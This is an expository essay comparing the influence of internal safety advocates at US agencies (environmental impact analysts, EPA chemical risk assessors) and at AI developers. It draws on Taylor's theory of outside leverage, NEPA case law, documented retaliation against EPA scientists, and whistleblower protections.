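# Public agencies and private AI developers as hosts for internal safety advocates

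## Internal safety advocates and where their leverage comes from

An internal safety advocate is an employee assigned to assess harm from the employer's own projects and press for changes. Many US public agencies have employed such staff for decades, including biologists who study what a dam will do to a river, toxicologists who review pesticides, and physicians who examine the trial data behind a new drug. AI developers have built comparable teams much more recently. In both settings, advocates depend on the organisation they criticise (their host) for their salary and standing, and someone else usually makes the final decision. Political scientists and lawyers have spent about forty years asking why agency managers heed some of these employees and ignore others. Their answers offer a starting point for thinking about AI developers.

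### What the advocates do, and who decides

*Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a 2025 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives the example of a fisheries scientist at the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds dams and other large water projects. Civil engineers are trained to build large structures and may give little weight to what those structures do to a river. A legal requirement to study the effects on fish obliges the agency to hire people who understand fish, and they probably care about fish too.

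An agency scientist can analyse a proposed dam and argue for changes, but a manager approves it. Stern (2010) found that people in these two roles also had different priorities in the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Members of the teams that do most of the day-to-day environmental review put more emphasis than other staff on reducing environmental and social harm and on avoiding litigation. Line officers, who typically decide after the review, cared most about efficient implementation and least about reducing impacts.

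At an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the counterpart is a researcher who tests a new model before its release. Much of the work is running evaluations, which test what the model can do (such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network) and how it behaves when it has an opportunity to cause harm. Staff then write a risk report, which presents the results and argues whether the remaining danger is acceptable. They advise managers to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards first, but executives make the decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides whether to follow them, and a board committee oversees the process.

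### Taylor's theory of outside leverage

The best-known account of how such employees gain influence is *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), by the public policy scholar Serge Taylor. Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service as they learned to write environmental impact statements, the reports on likely harm that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires before major federal actions. In *The National Environmental Policy Act*, Mandelker (2010) reviewed many later studies and still considered Taylor's the most careful and comprehensive. Like most of the others, Taylor's study concluded that NEPA had a moderately positive effect.

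The law behind that finding imposes an assessment duty, which is a legal requirement to study and record the likely harms of an action before or while taking it. The duty does not forbid the harm, so an agency that has fully described how a dam will destroy a salmon run may still build the dam. Why would a manager who cares little about salmon change the plans?

One possible source of leverage is the analysis itself, since managers may reconsider a decision when they learn from a report about harm they hadn't known of. Legal Planet treats this view as perhaps naïve. Congress passed NEPA partly because it believed agencies had little sympathy for the environment, and an unsympathetic manager may treat the new information as mere paperwork.

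Taylor's explanation works even if nobody in management changes their mind. It has four steps.

1. The law forces the agency to hire analysts, since its existing staff cannot write the required study.
2. People outside the agency can punish poor analysis, above all by taking the agency to court and delaying the project.
3. Managers who want their projects to survive now need the analysts, who know what a defensible study looks like.
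4. The analysts can bargain with that need. A biologist might tell the engineers that the study will hold up if they move a road away from a stream, and will be hard to defend if they do not.

Outside leverage is the influence that staff gain when someone outside the host can impose consequences on the host for ignoring their analysis. Staff may gain this influence without any change in rank.

According to Mandelker, Taylor tied the law's success or failure to the analysts' autonomy and influence, to the pressures inside each agency, and to internal and external pressures that depended on one another. Analysts need outsiders to make the threat of a lawsuit real, but those outsiders can't tell what to sue about without the analysts' findings. Ackerman (1990), in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service*, noted that people challenging the agency's decisions often relied on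 information that environmental review had made public.

Ackerman, a lawyer who had worked for the Forest Service for ten years, also described something close to a natural test of the theory. The agency often decided to sell timber from roadless areas even though its own staff dissented and its impact statements did not support the sales. Managers chose places they thought uncontroversial and hoped nobody would appeal. When someone did, the agency withdrew the decision because it expected almost certain defeat in court. This is one insider's account, given in a footnote without numbers, but it closely fits Taylor's second and third steps. It also shows a limit to the staff's leverage, since their dissent and analysis did not stop a sale unless an outsider objected.

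Ackerman's history supports the first step too. Until about 1970, most of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters. By 1990 they worked alongside wildlife biologists, geologists, archaeologists, sociologists and others, and he credited these professionals with better information and better-documented decisions. He cautioned that the Forest Service had begun to respond to changing public values before NEPA, and that a 1976 planning statute encouraged the same changes, so the effects of the two laws are hard to separate.

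Assessment duties can also change projects without any bargaining. Legal Planet describes two ways this can happen. First, new specialists may gradually change what the rest of an agency's staff regard as important, persuading them through years of working together rather than through a document. Second, managers may redesign a project so that its effects fall below the threshold for a full impact statement, which is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen has pointed out this incentive. It can backfire, since an agency may instead give up useful work, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire. Because either route can lead to a cleaner project, a cleaner project is not in itself evidence that analysts had leverage.

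### How courts shift influence inside an agency

Taylor's second step depends on how courts review agency decisions. Suppose the Army Corps approves a dam and a fishing club believes the agency overlooked the harm to salmon. The club may ask a federal court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. The judge relies on the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency considered in reaching its decision, rather than holding a fresh inquiry into the dam. Under the Chenery principle, the agency cannot defend the decision with reasons it thought of afterwards. A scientist's written warning in the record is therefore a problem for a manager who ignored it. Not every warning enters the record, however, because agencies commonly withhold internal drafts and memoranda as part of their private deliberations.

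Someone must also have the right to go to court. A private right of action is a private person's right to sue over a breach of a statute. A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a statute lets private persons bring to enforce a public law, even if they seek no compensation for themselves. If a law doesn't let private persons sue, enforcement depends on a public official who has the power, staff and will to act.

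The influence of an agency's internal experts also depends on how closely courts review its decisions. *Allocating Power Within Agencies* (Magill and Vermeule, 2011) contrasts two standards of review. In the 1930s and 1940s, a court might uphold a decision if it could imagine any rational ground for it, so agency heads, usually political appointees, were free to ignore expert advice. From the 1960s, courts moved to "hard look" review, which requires a reasoned connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes, and does not accept political considerations as a justification. An agency head now needs scientists who can make the decision technically defensible and lawyers who can say which factors the statute makes relevant, so influence shifts from the appointees to these professionals.

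Magill and Vermeule expect another outside enforcer, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, to have an effect similar to that of courts. This White House office reviews the costs and benefits of major regulations, so an agency economist can tell colleagues that their regulation won't get through without careful analysis.

Magill and Vermeule offer these effects as hypotheses and acknowledge that there is very little systematic evidence. Some of the possibilities they discuss work against the experts. Political appointees may present a policy choice as a scientific finding, using the scientists as cover for a decision they did not shape. The threat of litigation may also lead an agency to give its lawyers more say over the substance and its scientists less. Courts also relax their scrutiny in emergencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal appeals court upheld emergency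 rules under which aviation authorities had revoked the licences of a group of foreign pilots as security risks. Magill and Vermeule argue that when review is that deferential, influence shifts back to the political leadership.

Even a searching "hard look" review is more limited than the phrase suggests. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking*, an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, argues that the pressure to broaden an agency's outlook must come from outside, from the public through the courts, but adds that judges can address the substance of a policy only indirectly. They are wary of taking over decisions that belong to the executive. The bargaining in Taylor's fourth step matters so much because a court can send back a bad study of the salmon, but people within the agency have to negotiate a better design for the dam.

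### The trade-off of independence

Analysts' position within an organization affects their ability to bargain. *Economists in the Bureaucracy* (Shapiro and Stanley, 2016) quotes Taylor's warning that analysts should not be "integrated at the cost of being co-opted", nor so autonomous that they become irrelevant to the decision.

For *Structure and Process* (2017), the policy scholar Stuart Shapiro interviewed 16 practitioners of cost-benefit analysis and 16 of environmental impact assessment, who between them had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. The more independent analysts were, the more likely they were to be able to challenge the decision their agency preferred. But independent analysts also became involved in decisions later, and their separation could limit their long-term effect on the agency's culture. Practitioners still clearly preferred independence.

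The earlier paper with Stanley draws on interviews with 15 economists at regulatory agencies to show how they experience both sides of the trade-off. Some worked in the program office, the unit that drafts a regulation, where the managers whose plans they assessed also wrote their performance appraisals. "They don't have to say they want a particular outcome, but people aren't stupid," one economist remarked. Others complained that they were included too late, often after the agency had committed itself to an approach they thought wrongheaded. One described an ongoing campaign to be included from the start.

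Shapiro and Stanley also compared scores that researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, gave to regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2012. The scores, out of 60, covered the quality of each analysis and the agency's use of it. Agencies that relied only on economists in the program office averaged 26.55. Those that added a separate departmental office averaged 30.44, and those that relied mainly on a separate office averaged 30.52. The averages favour independent offices, but the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically significant, and Shapiro and Stanley warn against generalising from them.

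The interviews record what analysts believe about their influence, not how many decisions changed under each arrangement. People who write critical studies for a living might also be expected to favour arrangements that leave them free to do so. The economists' account of the trade-off is more convincing than their preference, because they complained about both sides of it.

Direct orders to falsify results seem to be a smaller part of the problem than one might expect. Shapiro's essay *Better Policy Analysis Makes for a Better World* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) reports on 48 interviews with analysts from dozens of federal agencies. He found no case of a politician telling analysts what answer to reach. Politics instead determined how much room analysts had, and they found it harder to be heard on more politically prominent issues. If the same holds within a company, safety staff will struggle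 most to be heard about the releases that matter most to the company.

### Five conditions for comparing hosts

This research points to five conditions that affect an internal safety advocate's influence. They apply to a company as well as to an agency.

The first is job protection. Many federal employees have civil service tenure, so an agency may dismiss them only for stated cause, with notice and a right of appeal. Most private employees in the United States, including those at AI developers, work at will, meaning either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Tenure does not protect employees completely, as the economists' remarks about appraisals show. A manager who cannot dismiss an analyst can still withhold a good rating or an interesting assignment.

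Visibility of the record refers to who outside the host can read what the advocate wrote, and when. A court can read an agency's administrative record and hold the agency to it. Outsiders can read a developer's internal risk report only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy gives them access, and confidentiality terms may prevent the author from describing it.

An advocate's authority can come from a statute or from company policy. A statute such as NEPA or SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, binds the host until legislators change it. A company safety policy may require more than any statute does, but the executives it constrains can usually have it rewritten. AI developers set up safety teams before any law required them to, so they had taken something like Taylor's first step without the second.

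Staff need to join before managers have committed themselves, and they need enough time to do the work. Agencies tend to take too long over decisions, while AI developers tend to allow too little time. Shapiro recommends deadlines and simpler, earlier analyses for agencies, because their decisions sometimes take decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may release several models a year, and a safety team may have weeks or less with the finished version.

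The last condition is who outside the host can enforce. This might be a court, if a citizens' group sues, or a regulator, a state attorney general or a reviewing office such as the one in the White House. Enforcement depends heavily on visibility, because people can make little use of a right to sue if they never learn that the staff objected. Publication without an enforcer can still embarrass a host, but managers may decide to tolerate the embarrassment. In the Forest Service's timber sales, outsiders could read an impact statement and appeal, but they still had to notice the sale in time.

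## Environmental analysts in US federal agencies after 1970

NEPA took effect on January 1, 1970. Taylor's theory depends on outsiders being able to punish poor analysis, but the Act does not provide for private lawsuits. Judges began letting outsiders enforce it through lawsuits in 1971.

### What section 102(2)(C) requires

Section 102(2)(C) of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, in the text current in 2025, requires the responsible official to produce a detailed statement whenever a federal agency proposes a law or plans any other major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harm the agency cannot avoid, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It must also compare short-term uses of the environment with long-term productivity and list any resources the action would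 commit irreversibly.

Before completing the statement, the official must consult every federal agency with legal jurisdiction or special expertise and obtain its comments. The statement and the comments then go to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the Act created. They also accompany the proposal through the agency's own review.

The duty falls on the official, who usually does not do the analysis. A biologist who drafts the chapter on fish has no right under the Act to have it published as written. In 2023 Congress came a little closer to protecting the analysis by requiring agencies to ensure the "professional integrity, including scientific integrity" of environmental documents. The same amendments required agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under agency supervision. The person assessing a pipeline may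 therefore work for the pipeline company, although the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it.

### How Calvert Cliffs made the duty enforceable

At first, agencies did little to comply. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, reports that early reviews were typically under ten pages, and links their brevity to the lack of a right to sue. That changed in 1971, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Opponents of a nuclear plant in Maryland had challenged the Commission's rules for considering environmental harm. The Commission replied that the Act was vague and left it wide discretion.

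Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the Act's general policy of protecting the environment was flexible and might not require any particular result, but that the procedures in section 102 "establish a strict standard of compliance". Courts could therefore order an agency to follow those procedures. The D.C. Circuit told the Commission to revise its rules in four respects.

The ruling helped analysts in two ways. The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had to consider environmental values itself at each major stage after the staff's evaluation and recommendation, rather than sit back "like an umpire" and settle only the disputes that parties brought to its hearings. A staff finding was therefore supposed to count even when no outsider raised it. The court also treated the written statement as evidence of whether the agency had done its job, and Wright valued it because it let outsiders weigh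 the costs and benefits for themselves.

Within weeks, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as notice to every federal agency. According to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the Commission stopped licensing nuclear plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules. The plant's opponents had won a delay and a proper study, but the Commission licensed the first Calvert Cliffs reactor in 1974.

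### One impact statement, from staff draft to injunction

A dispute over cattle grazing shows what can happen to an analyst's objection at each stage. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) oversees grazing on about 160 million acres of public land in the western United States. In 2002 its parent agency, the Interior Department, set out to loosen the grazing rules. The changes would reduce the public's say in grazing decisions and give the BLM up to 24 months to act on damaged land, instead of requiring action by the start of the next grazing year. They would also spread any large cut in a rancher's herd over five years. The Ninth Circuit described what followed in *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2011).

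The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) asked a team of its own specialists to review its proposed rule changes. In July 2002 they warned that shutting out the public would lead to poorer decisions and environmental harm. The BLM made no substantial changes. A second team, which included a wildlife biologist, a fisheries biologist, a hydrologist and a soil scientist, completed a draft impact statement in November 2003. They predicted "a slow long-term adverse effect on wildlife and biological diversity in general" and calculated that the new delays could add up to seven years. The BLM still published the proposed rules the following month.

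Two of the second team's authors later described what happened to their draft. One of them, the hydrologist Bill Brookes, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Land Study on Grazing Denounced* that more than a year and a half of the specialists' work was changed in a matter of weeks. In High Country News' *New grazing rules ride on doctored science*, he said that he and his colleagues "were cut off from the process" while a small group in Washington rewrote their sections. The final statement omitted, without comment, the predictions of harm to wildlife and streamside habitat.

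Bud Cribley, who ran the BLM's rangeland programme, defended the rewrite, telling the Los Angeles Times that the draft had "needed a lot of work" and that the changes were based on good science. The BLM later dismissed the two men's conclusions as personal opinion and unsubstantiated assertion. In an interview quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grazing Regulations Include Doctored Environmental Analysis*, the biologist Erick Campbell answered that managers had removed findings from peer-reviewed work in major journals.

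Until then, managers had lost little more than the new team's time by ignoring the analysts. Both men were career civil servants, and nobody had dismissed them, but job security did not keep them involved in the decision. They left the agency in early 2005 after 25 and 30 years, Brookes partly out of frustration.

The objection became harder to dismiss when other agencies raised it too. The US Fish and Wildlife Service warned that doubling the time for corrective action could be "extremely detrimental" to wildlife and the long-term health of the range. The Environmental Protection Agency and several state wildlife departments raised similar concerns. BLM managers could take their own biologist off the project, but they could not remove another agency's. They could still avoid meeting with other agencies, and a Fish and Wildlife spokesman told High Country News that his agency never finalised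 its report because it could not get a meeting with BLM officials.

The BLM now had to put its reasons in writing, and some of them were weak. It argued that slower enforcement would matter little because grazing had caused only 16 percent of allotments (the parcels where ranchers graze their animals) to fail its standards in the areas it had studied, which were about a third of the land. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that even if the figure held everywhere, 16 percent of the total was more than 25 million acres, and the BLM had not examined how the new monitoring requirements would affect that land.

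The BLM adopted the rules in July 2006. In June 2007 a federal judge in Idaho ruled for the environmental groups that had sued and barred the agency from enforcing the rules. The BLM dropped its appeal in December 2008, but two ranching organisations continued theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction.

The deleted draft was in the administrative record, and the appeals judges quoted it repeatedly. They ruled against the BLM because it had offered "no reasoned analysis whatsoever" for a conclusion that contradicted its own experts and the Fish and Wildlife Service, without having to decide whether Campbell and Brookes were right about wildlife. Managers lost the entire set of rules because the objection had been ignored.

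The case supports only part of Taylor's theory. The court punished the agency for ignoring its analysts, but this came more than three and a half years after they finished the draft, when at least two of them had left. The prospect of a lawsuit had given them no bargaining power when managers were deciding what to publish. The injunction also rested on the Endangered Species Act as well as NEPA, since the judges found that the BLM had broken the act by failing to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service.

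### The duty to answer opposing views

The judges relied partly on a regulation that no longer exists. It was one of the Council on Environmental Quality's national rules for carrying out NEPA. It required a final statement to discuss "any responsible opposing view" that the draft had not adequately covered, and to give the agency's response. A companion rule required agencies to consider and answer the comments they received.

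An agency could still reject the opposing view, but it had to describe that view and explain its reasons in a public document that a judge might read. The rule covered critics both inside and outside the agency. In the grazing case, the Ninth Circuit applied it to warnings from the BLM's own experts as well as those from other agencies. The court concluded that an agency that does not respond meaningfully to serious expert comments turns the impact statement into an exercise in "form over substance".

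The same court took a similar approach in early 2025, in a case about the Agriculture Department's wildlife-control programme. According to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, the judges found the programme's environmental assessment (a shorter document than a full impact statement) inadequate because it did not properly explain how the agency had dealt with scientific uncertainty. They considered meaningful engagement with contrary scientific views a core obligation under NEPA.

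Such a duty does not necessarily favour the environmental analyst, because an industry consultant may also hold a responsible opposing view, and industry tends to be better represented. *After the vote* (Struthers, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on how agencies use climate evidence, cites a finding that business groups were roughly nine times more likely than public interest groups to comment on federal rules. The review also warns that when science is contested, agencies may present competing evidence as equally valid even if the best research points one way.

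### Who can sue

NEPA has no citizen-suit clause, so plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that courts have long allowed this. Courts commonly ask whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard behind the "hard look" review described earlier.

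A plaintiff also needs standing, a personal stake in the outcome. This requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the decision caused and a ruling could remedy. In NEPA cases, courts are more lenient about cause and remedy once the plaintiff shows a connection to the affected place. The injury must also be of a kind that NEPA exists to prevent. Organisations can sue on behalf of their members. In the grazing case, the founder of Western Watersheds Project named parcels in four states that he visited, studied and enjoyed. The Ninth Circuit accepted this, but would not have accepted a general concern about the West's rangeland.

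An analyst does not gain the right to sue under NEPA by writing an analysis or by having managers delete its findings. The analyst must hope that someone who uses the land notices the deletion and can afford a lawyer.

A plaintiff usually has to wait for the agency's final decision before suing, and by then managers have committed themselves. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard a dispute over how early a challenge can begin. The Air Force plans to explode expired munitions in Guam, and a nonprofit there wants to contest the plan before the territory's environmental regulator has approved it. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*, the justices seemed reluctant to make the nonprofit wait.

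The Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act have their own citizen-suit clauses. Under the Endangered Species Act, a private person with standing can ask a court to stop anyone, including a federal agency, from violating the Act. The Act also limits what agencies may decide, because they must ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. Under section 505 of the Clean Water Act, citizens whose interests are affected can sue a polluter for breaching a discharge limit, and the court can impose financial penalties. Both clauses allow suits directly against private companies, whereas a NEPA suit targets a federal agency and normally affects a company only when its project needs federal money or approval.

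The 2023 amendments to NEPA expressly allow a project's sponsor, but no one else, to ask a court to set a schedule when an agency misses its deadline for completing a review. People who think a review is poor must still sue under the APA.

### What plaintiffs can win, and whether analysts change decisions

A plaintiff who wins a NEPA suit gets a better environmental study, but the agency can still make the same decision. The Supreme Court made this explicit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. An appeals court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for offsetting the resort's harm. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It wrote that the Forest Service, after following the required procedure, could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire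 mule deer herd. According to *NEPA Without CEQ*, an article in the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law, nobody has ever successfully challenged the substance of an agency's decision under NEPA.

Delay is therefore the main burden plaintiffs can impose, and it can be long. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen*, by lawyers who have represented mining interests, attributes a 17-year delay at an Alaska gold mine to NEPA reviews and litigation. Even a much shorter delay may give a manager with a budget and a construction schedule good reason to listen to the biologist.

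It is hard to establish how often managers listen, because the evidence consists mostly of case studies and interviews, such as Taylor's, rather than counts of changed decisions. Dobkin's history allows a rough before-and-after comparison, since agencies wrote very thin reviews until plaintiffs could sue them under the same statute. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits made agencies do more analysis, but more analysis may not change the decision. Struthers and colleagues found that an agency's procedures, its mission and the expertise and values of its staff all affect its use of evidence, so it is difficult to credit any particular improvement to NEPA.

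Lawsuits are also rare relative to the number of decisions. More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the vast majority never receive a full impact statement, according to Legal Planet. Danko and colleagues counted 471 federal appeals court decisions on NEPA from 2006 to 2025, about 24 a year. Their count excludes the lower courts, where many more cases end. Even so, an analyst working on a routine project has little reason to expect a judge to read the file, and the leverage that analysts gain from possible lawsuits is concentrated in projects with organised opponents.

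Critics argue that fear of litigation mainly produces paperwork. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025, in a passage that Mondaq quotes, that intrusive rulings had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and prepare ever longer statements. Advice from the law firm WilmerHale suggests how developers approach environmental review. Its *One Year After Seven County* (2026) tells project sponsors to make sure the written record clearly explains the reasons for any omissions from the analysis. It adds that reaching milestones such as the start of construction can strengthen the argument against cancelling an approval.

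Neither point refutes Taylor, but managers who fear a lawsuit can ask a lawyer to strengthen their defence instead of asking the biologist to improve the design. BLM managers rewrote the analysis and lost in court, though a more carefully argued rewrite might have survived.

### Weaker courts and fewer national rules since 2025

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such a defence easier in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a federal board's approval of a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices ruled 8–0 that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that the board did not have to study separate projects upstream and downstream of the line, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They added that a flawed study does not necessarily invalidate the approval. WilmerHale examined 44 later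 decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80 percent, so an analyst who warns that a study won't survive in court is now less likely to be right. When agencies lost, judges tended to send the study back while leaving the approval in force, which removes much of the delay that managers feared. By November 2025, environmentalists quoted in Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* had become "more cautious" about suing.

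The Council on Environmental Quality has also rescinded the national regulations, including the duty to answer responsible opposing views, through an interim rule in early 2025 and a final rule in January 2026 (*One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2026). Agencies now follow their own procedures, which WilmerHale describes as generally less prescriptive. The statute still requires them to obtain and publish comments from expert agencies, so an objection like the Fish and Wildlife Service's can still reach the public, but no national regulation requires a written answer to it. Judges still enforce the Act in some cases. Since *Seven County*, a federal court in Alaska has ruled against the Forest Service for defining a project's purpose so narrowly that the definition decided the outcome in advance. Farber (2026) observes in *What's Left of NEPA?* that advocates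 of faster permitting still treat weakening the Act as a top priority, so further cuts may follow.

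## Chemical risk assessors and dissenting staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency

Scientists who review new industrial chemicals at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have a much shorter deadline and a much smaller audience than staff who prepare environmental impact statements, which are public and can be challenged in court by outsiders. In June 2021, four of these scientists complained to the agency's inspector general, a watchdog inside the EPA whose budget Congress sets separately. They said managers had altered their findings to make chemicals look safer and had punished them for objecting. A fifth scientist joined them that August. Because outsiders had little part in these reviews, the case shows how far job protection can help an internal safety advocate with almost no outside leverage.

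### A 90-day review before a chemical reaches the market

According to ProPublica's account of the complaints, a company needs the EPA's permission to bring a new chemical to market, and the agency must regulate any chemical that could pose an unreasonable risk. The Toxic Substances Control Act gives the EPA 90 days to decide.

The scientists who assess harm to human health often have little or no test data on the chemical itself. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024), one of five reports with that title, they rely instead on studies of an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure. They take a "point of departure" from those studies, usually the lowest dose at which test animals showed harm. The choice of analogue can determine which hazards appear in the assessment, but assessors had no written guidance on how to choose one.

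Before 2016 the division fully assessed about one in five of the chemicals submitted to it. Congress then required a full assessment of every chemical but left the deadline at 90 days, and the division received no extra staff. One witness called the deadline "ridiculous" and told investigators that everyone knew the division could not meet it. Late cases joined a backlog that political appointees pressed managers to clear. Another witness described the pressure as "pushing us like animals in a farm".

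The EPA told each applicant its tentative conclusion, and the applicant could dispute it and send new information at any stage. The average case went through two or three such rounds. Cases moved faster when assessors identified fewer hazards, so a scientist who found a hazard made more work for everyone and added to the backlog.

People outside the agency could see little of the argument because companies may claim a chemical's identity and other details as confidential business information. Someone who doesn't know what the chemical is can hardly contest the choice of analogue.

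### How managers changed the findings

In early 2020 an assessor concluded that a new chemical was toxic to reproduction. The manufacturer objected, and the dispute centered on a study in which researchers had given animals an analogue of the chemical in arachis (peanut) oil. The assessor thought the study unreliable because the oil and the analogue belonged to the same chemical class. The animals' enzymes might have broken down the oil instead of some of the analogue, in which case the study would have understated the harm from the analogue's breakdown products.

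In another of the reports, the EPA Office of Inspector General described what appears to be the same case. A second assessor then took it over, agreed with the first, and defended the finding in a memorandum to the company. In a call that July, a senior science adviser at the EPA told the company that it was raising "valid points". In August he told the company that the EPA would drop the reproductive hazard. The final assessment, in February 2021, relied on the company's preferred analogue.

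The adviser testified that he simply disagreed about whether the oil could hide the toxicity. He may have been right, and the inspector general's reports on retaliation did not settle the scientific question. But the agency had no procedure for recording or resolving such disagreements. Neither the adviser nor the office's deputy director was in the assessors' chain of command, and nobody formally ordered the assessors to change anything. Drafts went back and forth until someone gave way. The deputy director complained that the assessors were "trying to indict every chemical" and wrote that their failure to follow her approach "could be considered insubordination".

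The chemist Martin Phillips found that someone had replaced his assessment of a chemical with a milder one. He told The Intercept (2021) that his version had put exposure at more than 15,000 times the safe dose, while the replacement described a slight risk for which "you just need to wear a dust mask".

The scientists' representatives, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), argued that the problem went well beyond these assessments. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) cited an earlier inspector general's finding that the EPA had completed 3,830 reviews under the 2016 law without keeping a single chemical off the market. That figure is weaker evidence of lax review than it seems, because the agency can also allow a chemical to be sold on conditions, such as protective equipment for workers. But the same inspector general concluded that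 the EPA had no reasonable assurance that its reviews were dealing properly with risks.

### What the inspector general found about each scientist

The inspector general published the five reports in September 2024, more than three years after the first complaint. He found that managers had retaliated against three of the five scientists. The public versions omit all names, but Phillips, William Irwin and Sarah Gallagher told ProPublica they were the three. The Hill reported what the inspector general had found about each.

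Irwin, a toxicologist, received a lower rating for his main duty in 2020. His supervisor blamed delays on "differences of opinion" in written comments, and testified that the rating might have been higher if someone had said to disregard scientific disagreements. A draft staffing plan that spring had kept Irwin in the new chemicals division. The senior science adviser objected in an email the next day that some people "should not be in the same branch", and a manager moved Irwin elsewhere. The inspector general found that both the rating and the transfer were retaliation.

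Gallagher's supervisor punished her even though she had won at least one of her arguments. In 2020 managers asked her to change an assessment, and she objected that the change would relabel harm to a fetus as harm to the mother. Colleagues discussed the case at a meeting and agreed with her. The EPA Office of Inspector General quoted an email in which the senior science adviser suggested letting her write up the assessment to "build the record" of her performance. Her supervisor later lowered her rating and withheld an award of cash or time off, and the inspector general found that both actions were retaliatory.

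Phillips also received a lower rating, which the inspector general judged to be retaliation. According to ProPublica, someone had deleted a report in which he noted that a chemical caused miscarriages and birth defects in rats. After he asked for it to be restored, managers removed him from the new chemicals division.

The other two scientists did not succeed. One had written the memorandum defending the finding of a reproductive hazard, and a manager later withheld a promotion from that scientist. The other alleged eight acts of retaliation and eventually resigned. The EPA Office of Inspector General confirmed that managers had altered the second scientist's conclusions, but accepted the agency's reasons for how it had treated the scientist.

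The day after PEER filed the complaint, an EPA official exposed the first four scientists by sending copies, with their names still visible, to everyone accused in it. Her covering email acknowledged that the scientists were entitled to whistleblower protection.

After the reports came out, the EPA promised managers refresher training and said it was considering further action. It blamed the problems on the political leadership of the first Trump administration, but PEER replied that many of them had continued under President Biden. Press coverage had already led to some changes. After The Intercept published a ten-part series on the scientists' allegations, the agency set up two internal councils on science policy, and three of the career officials named in the complaints left.

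### The parallel with testing AI models before release

This is the agency case closest to the work of a safety team at an AI developer. Chemical risk assessors and AI safety evaluators must both judge a product before the public has used it, based on limited tests that leave room for honest disagreement. They work to deadlines, with commercial secrets, for managers who constantly hear complaints about delay. An evaluator who reports that a model may help someone build a weapon can expect to be asked whether the test is too pessimistic, just as a toxicologist who reports a birth defect can.

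The incentive to approve a product despite staff concerns is probably stronger at a frontier AI developer than at the EPA. Chemical companies had to make their case to the EPA from outside, and the agency had a legal duty to regulate unreasonable risks. At a developer, the risk assessors work for the company that wants to sell the model, and its executives decide whether the evidence is good enough.

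### Tenure and the Whistleblower Protection Act in operation

A federal agency can dismiss a tenured employee only if doing so promotes "the efficiency of the service", for example because of misconduct or poor work. It must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, let the employee answer with a lawyer's help, and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a body of presidential appointees that hears federal employment disputes and can order reinstatement. Staff at AI developers, who work at will, have no such appeal, and neither do most federal employees in their probationary period, usually the first year.

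The Whistleblower Protection Act covers lesser penalties as well as dismissal. It protects most executive branch employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of one of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The last of these matters most to a risk assessor, because a chemical or a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. The Act covers only government employees, though bills in Congress would apply the same standard to people who work on AI.

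An employee who brings a claim must first show that the disclosure contributed to the penalty. It is usually enough to show that the manager knew of the disclosure and acted fairly soon afterwards. The agency must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the disclosure.

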